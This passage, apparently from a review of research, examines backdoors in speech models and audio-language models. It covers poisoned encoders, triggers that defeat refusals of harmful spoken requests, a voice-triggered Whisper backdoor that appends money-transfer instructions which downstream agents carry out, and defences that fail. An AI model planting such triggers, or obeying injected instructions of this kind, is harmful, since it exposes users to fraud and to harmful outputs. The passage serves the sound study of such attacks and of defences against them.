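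In the last test, the encoder from a poisoned pipeline was frozen and the other parts were trained on clean data. This was the most realistic test for a developer who downloads an encoder. The backdoor stopped working for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, the click still made the model answer "angry" for 63.5% of clips with a different emotion.

Some of those answers could be ordinary mistakes, because even the clean pipeline recognised only about 61% of emotions. If its errors were spread evenly over the five wrong answers, each would be given for about 8% of clean clips. The click must therefore account for most of the 63.5%.

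Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training removes a backdoor when the attacker's answer clearly conflicts with the true one, as a false transcript does. Labelling a frightened voice as angry is a less obvious error because the two can sound alike. This explanation is plausible, though ordinary training recordings would rarely contain the click, so they would not directly contradict the backdoor. The connector may simply have learned to pass on the information useful for processing clean speech and drop the changes the click caused.

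That would also help explain why the HuBERT backdoor was more persistent. The click's effect depends on how later parts of the model process the changed encoder output, and newly trained parts may not produce the result the attacker intended. The siren makes HuBERT's output nearly the same for every recording, which leaves later parts with little information about the speech. An attacker who wants to disrupt a system may therefore need less control over its later training than one who wants to insert a particular phrase.

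Defences designed for small classifiers can also fail here. One method groups the training clips for a label by their internal representations, on the assumption that poisoned clips will form a separate group. With the standard two groups, Fortier and colleagues found that the method mostly separated male from female speakers. Four groups did isolate the poisoned clips, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, using knowledge a defender wouldn't have. Detectors that look for changed labels, such as STEP, are harder to apply to transcripts, where a mild distortion might change one word without changing the meaning. Wang and colleagues tested STEP's transfer only on systems with a fixed set of answers.

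Fortier and colleagues tested no preprocessing defence. Their click was as loud as the speech, so the results say little about fainter triggers.

### Triggers that make a model answer harmful requests

In *Hidden in the Noise*, the attacker wants an audio-language model to answer harmful spoken requests that it would normally refuse. The experimenters altered 5% of the harmful requests in a fine-tuning dataset, adding the trigger and replacing the refusal with an answer. They tested three models and five kinds of trigger, then put the voice activity detector Silero VAD in front of each model. In each cell, the first figure is the attack success rate without the detector and the second is the rate with it:

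| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 100%, 55.0% | 100%, 95.0% | 100%, 100% |
| Emotion | 100%, 35.0% | 100%, 97.9% | 100%, 96.0% |
| Background noise | 82.0%, 3.0% | 98.0%, 0% | 86.0%, 1.0% |
| Accent | 34.3%, 15.0% | 40.7%, 42.2% | 78.2%, 68.0% |
| Volume | 6.2%, 6.2% | 5.2%, 3.8% | 3.4%, 3.4% |

The volume trigger appears to have had no effect. On average, the models answered 4.9% of requests with the trigger and 10.4% of those without it.

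On this dataset, the models refused nearly all requests without the accent trigger, so the accent clearly made a difference. On a second set of harmful requests, AdvBench, the average attack success rate was similar, at 53.0%. But the models also failed to refuse 45.3% of those requests without the trigger, so the accent added at most about eight percentage points, and most of the apparent success came from a general loss of refusals.

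The voice activity detector's success against background noise is surprising if the noise ran through the whole recording, as the paper's formula implies. The detector cuts only the stretches without speech, so it keeps any noise that overlaps the words. Perhaps the models relied on the noise in the pauses, where it stands out most, or perhaps the noise lay mainly outside the speech. Either way, the result doesn't show that a voice activity detector can remove a sound that overlaps a word.

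The paper calls the detector largely ineffective against speaking-rate and emotion triggers. That is true of the two newer models, but on Qwen2-Audio the detector removed almost half of the effect of speaking rate and more than half of the effect of emotion. Cutting out pauses changes the rhythm of speech, so a detector may weaken such triggers even though there is no separate sound to delete.

The second defence, Fine-Mixing, combines the backdoored model's parameters with those of a clean model. It disabled the emotion and noise triggers in Qwen2-Audio without reducing refusals. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the attack success rate mainly by damaging the model, which then refused at most 22% of harmful requests that contained no trigger and often produced irrelevant text. In MiniCPM-o, the noise trigger still worked 92.8% of the time.

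"Accuracy" in these experiments means the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%. The high accuracy with Silero VAD doesn't show that the models still understood ordinary questions. The main experiments did not test compression, low-pass filtering, noise suppression or playback through a loudspeaker.

### What free text allows an attacker to do

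Free-text output can make a backdoor harder to plant, but it also gives the attacker more ways to use one. Krčo and colleagues used a person's voice as the trigger and tried three kinds of output. The easiest, the fixed phrase described earlier, worked 90.2% of the time.

A subtler attack, which reversed the speaker's meaning by adding or removing "not", worked on only 35.0% of suitable clips. It also did more damage to ordinary transcription, raising the word error rate on one benchmark from 6.7% to 19.7%. The model had to recognise the speaker and make a grammatical change that depended on the sentence, which is much harder than attaching one label to one sound.

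In the third attack, Whisper ended the transcript with an added instruction to transfer money for 93.2% of the target speaker's clips. The experimenters gave a sample of these transcripts to four language models that could operate a simulated bank account. Between 47.9% and 82.3% of the transcripts led to a transfer, depending on the language model. None of these language models had a backdoor. The instruction appeared to come from their user, and they did not receive the audio that could have revealed the problem.

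### Does a voice trigger withstand filtering?

Krčo and colleagues argue that defences against added sounds have nothing to remove when the trigger is a person's natural voice. They also write that earlier triggers based on timbre, emotion or room echo withstand input filters, but they did not test those triggers and rely on reasoning and other people's experiments.

They tested their own trigger against noise, echo, a telephone-band filter and voice anonymisation, but not against any codec, noise suppressor or voice activity detector. The telephone-band filter, the only ordinary filter they tested, had a larger effect than noise or echo.

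With the telephone-band filter, the attack success rates of three separately trained models averaged 53.2%, and their standard deviation was 49.0 percentage points. Three percentages can have this average and standard deviation only if one is no more than about 2%, one is near 60% and one is above 95%. The filter therefore disabled the backdoor almost completely in one model and left it nearly intact in another. The same calculation for noise puts the lowest success rate at about 50%.

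The models differed only in random choices during training, such as which clips to use and in what order. Testing only one backdoored model could have suggested either that a telephone line stops the attack or that it makes no difference.

Anonymisation alters speech more than a filter does because it changes the voice itself. One of the two methods shifts the resonances that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The other recognises the words and regenerates them in a different voice. For one target speaker, the attack success rate on Whisper was 7.3% after the first method and 0% after the second. When the attacker included anonymised clips in the poisoned data, the rates rose to 74.0% and 64.4%.

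The last figure is hard to interpret without a control. If the second method gives different people similar voices, a model that has learned to respond to the anonymised target might respond to other anonymised speakers too. Krčo and colleagues don't report how often that happened. That backdoor would still be harmful, but it wouldn't single out one person, and the model's owner would be more likely to notice it.

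### Are larger models easier to backdoor?

The same study compares eight models of different sizes and designs, which is the most direct evidence on whether size matters. These are the average attack success rates for four target speakers:

| Model | What it does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Transcribes speech | 25.9% |
| Whisper medium | Transcribes speech | 59.8% |
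| Whisper large | Transcribes speech | 86.8% |
| Parakeet | Transcribes speech | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Takes audio and text | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Takes audio and text | 20.5% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | Takes audio and text | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | Takes audio and text | 18.0% |

The attack worked better on larger versions of Whisper, but among the three Qwen models it worked better on smaller ones. Results also depended heavily on the speaker. For one speaker, whose voice the experimenters used in most of their tests, the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B succeeded 92.4% of the time.

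The low averages for the audio-language models may be due as much to the attack as to the models. Krčo and colleagues used Whisper medium for most of their detailed experiments, and their method may not suit a model that also takes text. The attack was also less selective on Qwen2.5-Omni, where it caused failures often enough that an owner would soon notice. On one benchmark of ordinary speech, the 3B version produced the attacker's phrase for 26.12% of recordings and the 7B version for 19.46%, while Whisper medium never produced it.

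Once planted, however, the backdoor was harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B than from Whisper medium. Fine-tuning on clean recordings of the European Parliament reduced the attack success rate on Whisper to at most 2.3% for either speaker tested. On Qwen, the average rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen on clean interviews with other people worked better, but one speaker's voice still activated the backdoor 30.2% of the time. The backdoor disappeared for both speakers only when the clean data included their own speech with correct transcripts. A developer who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger has no particular reason to collect that speech.
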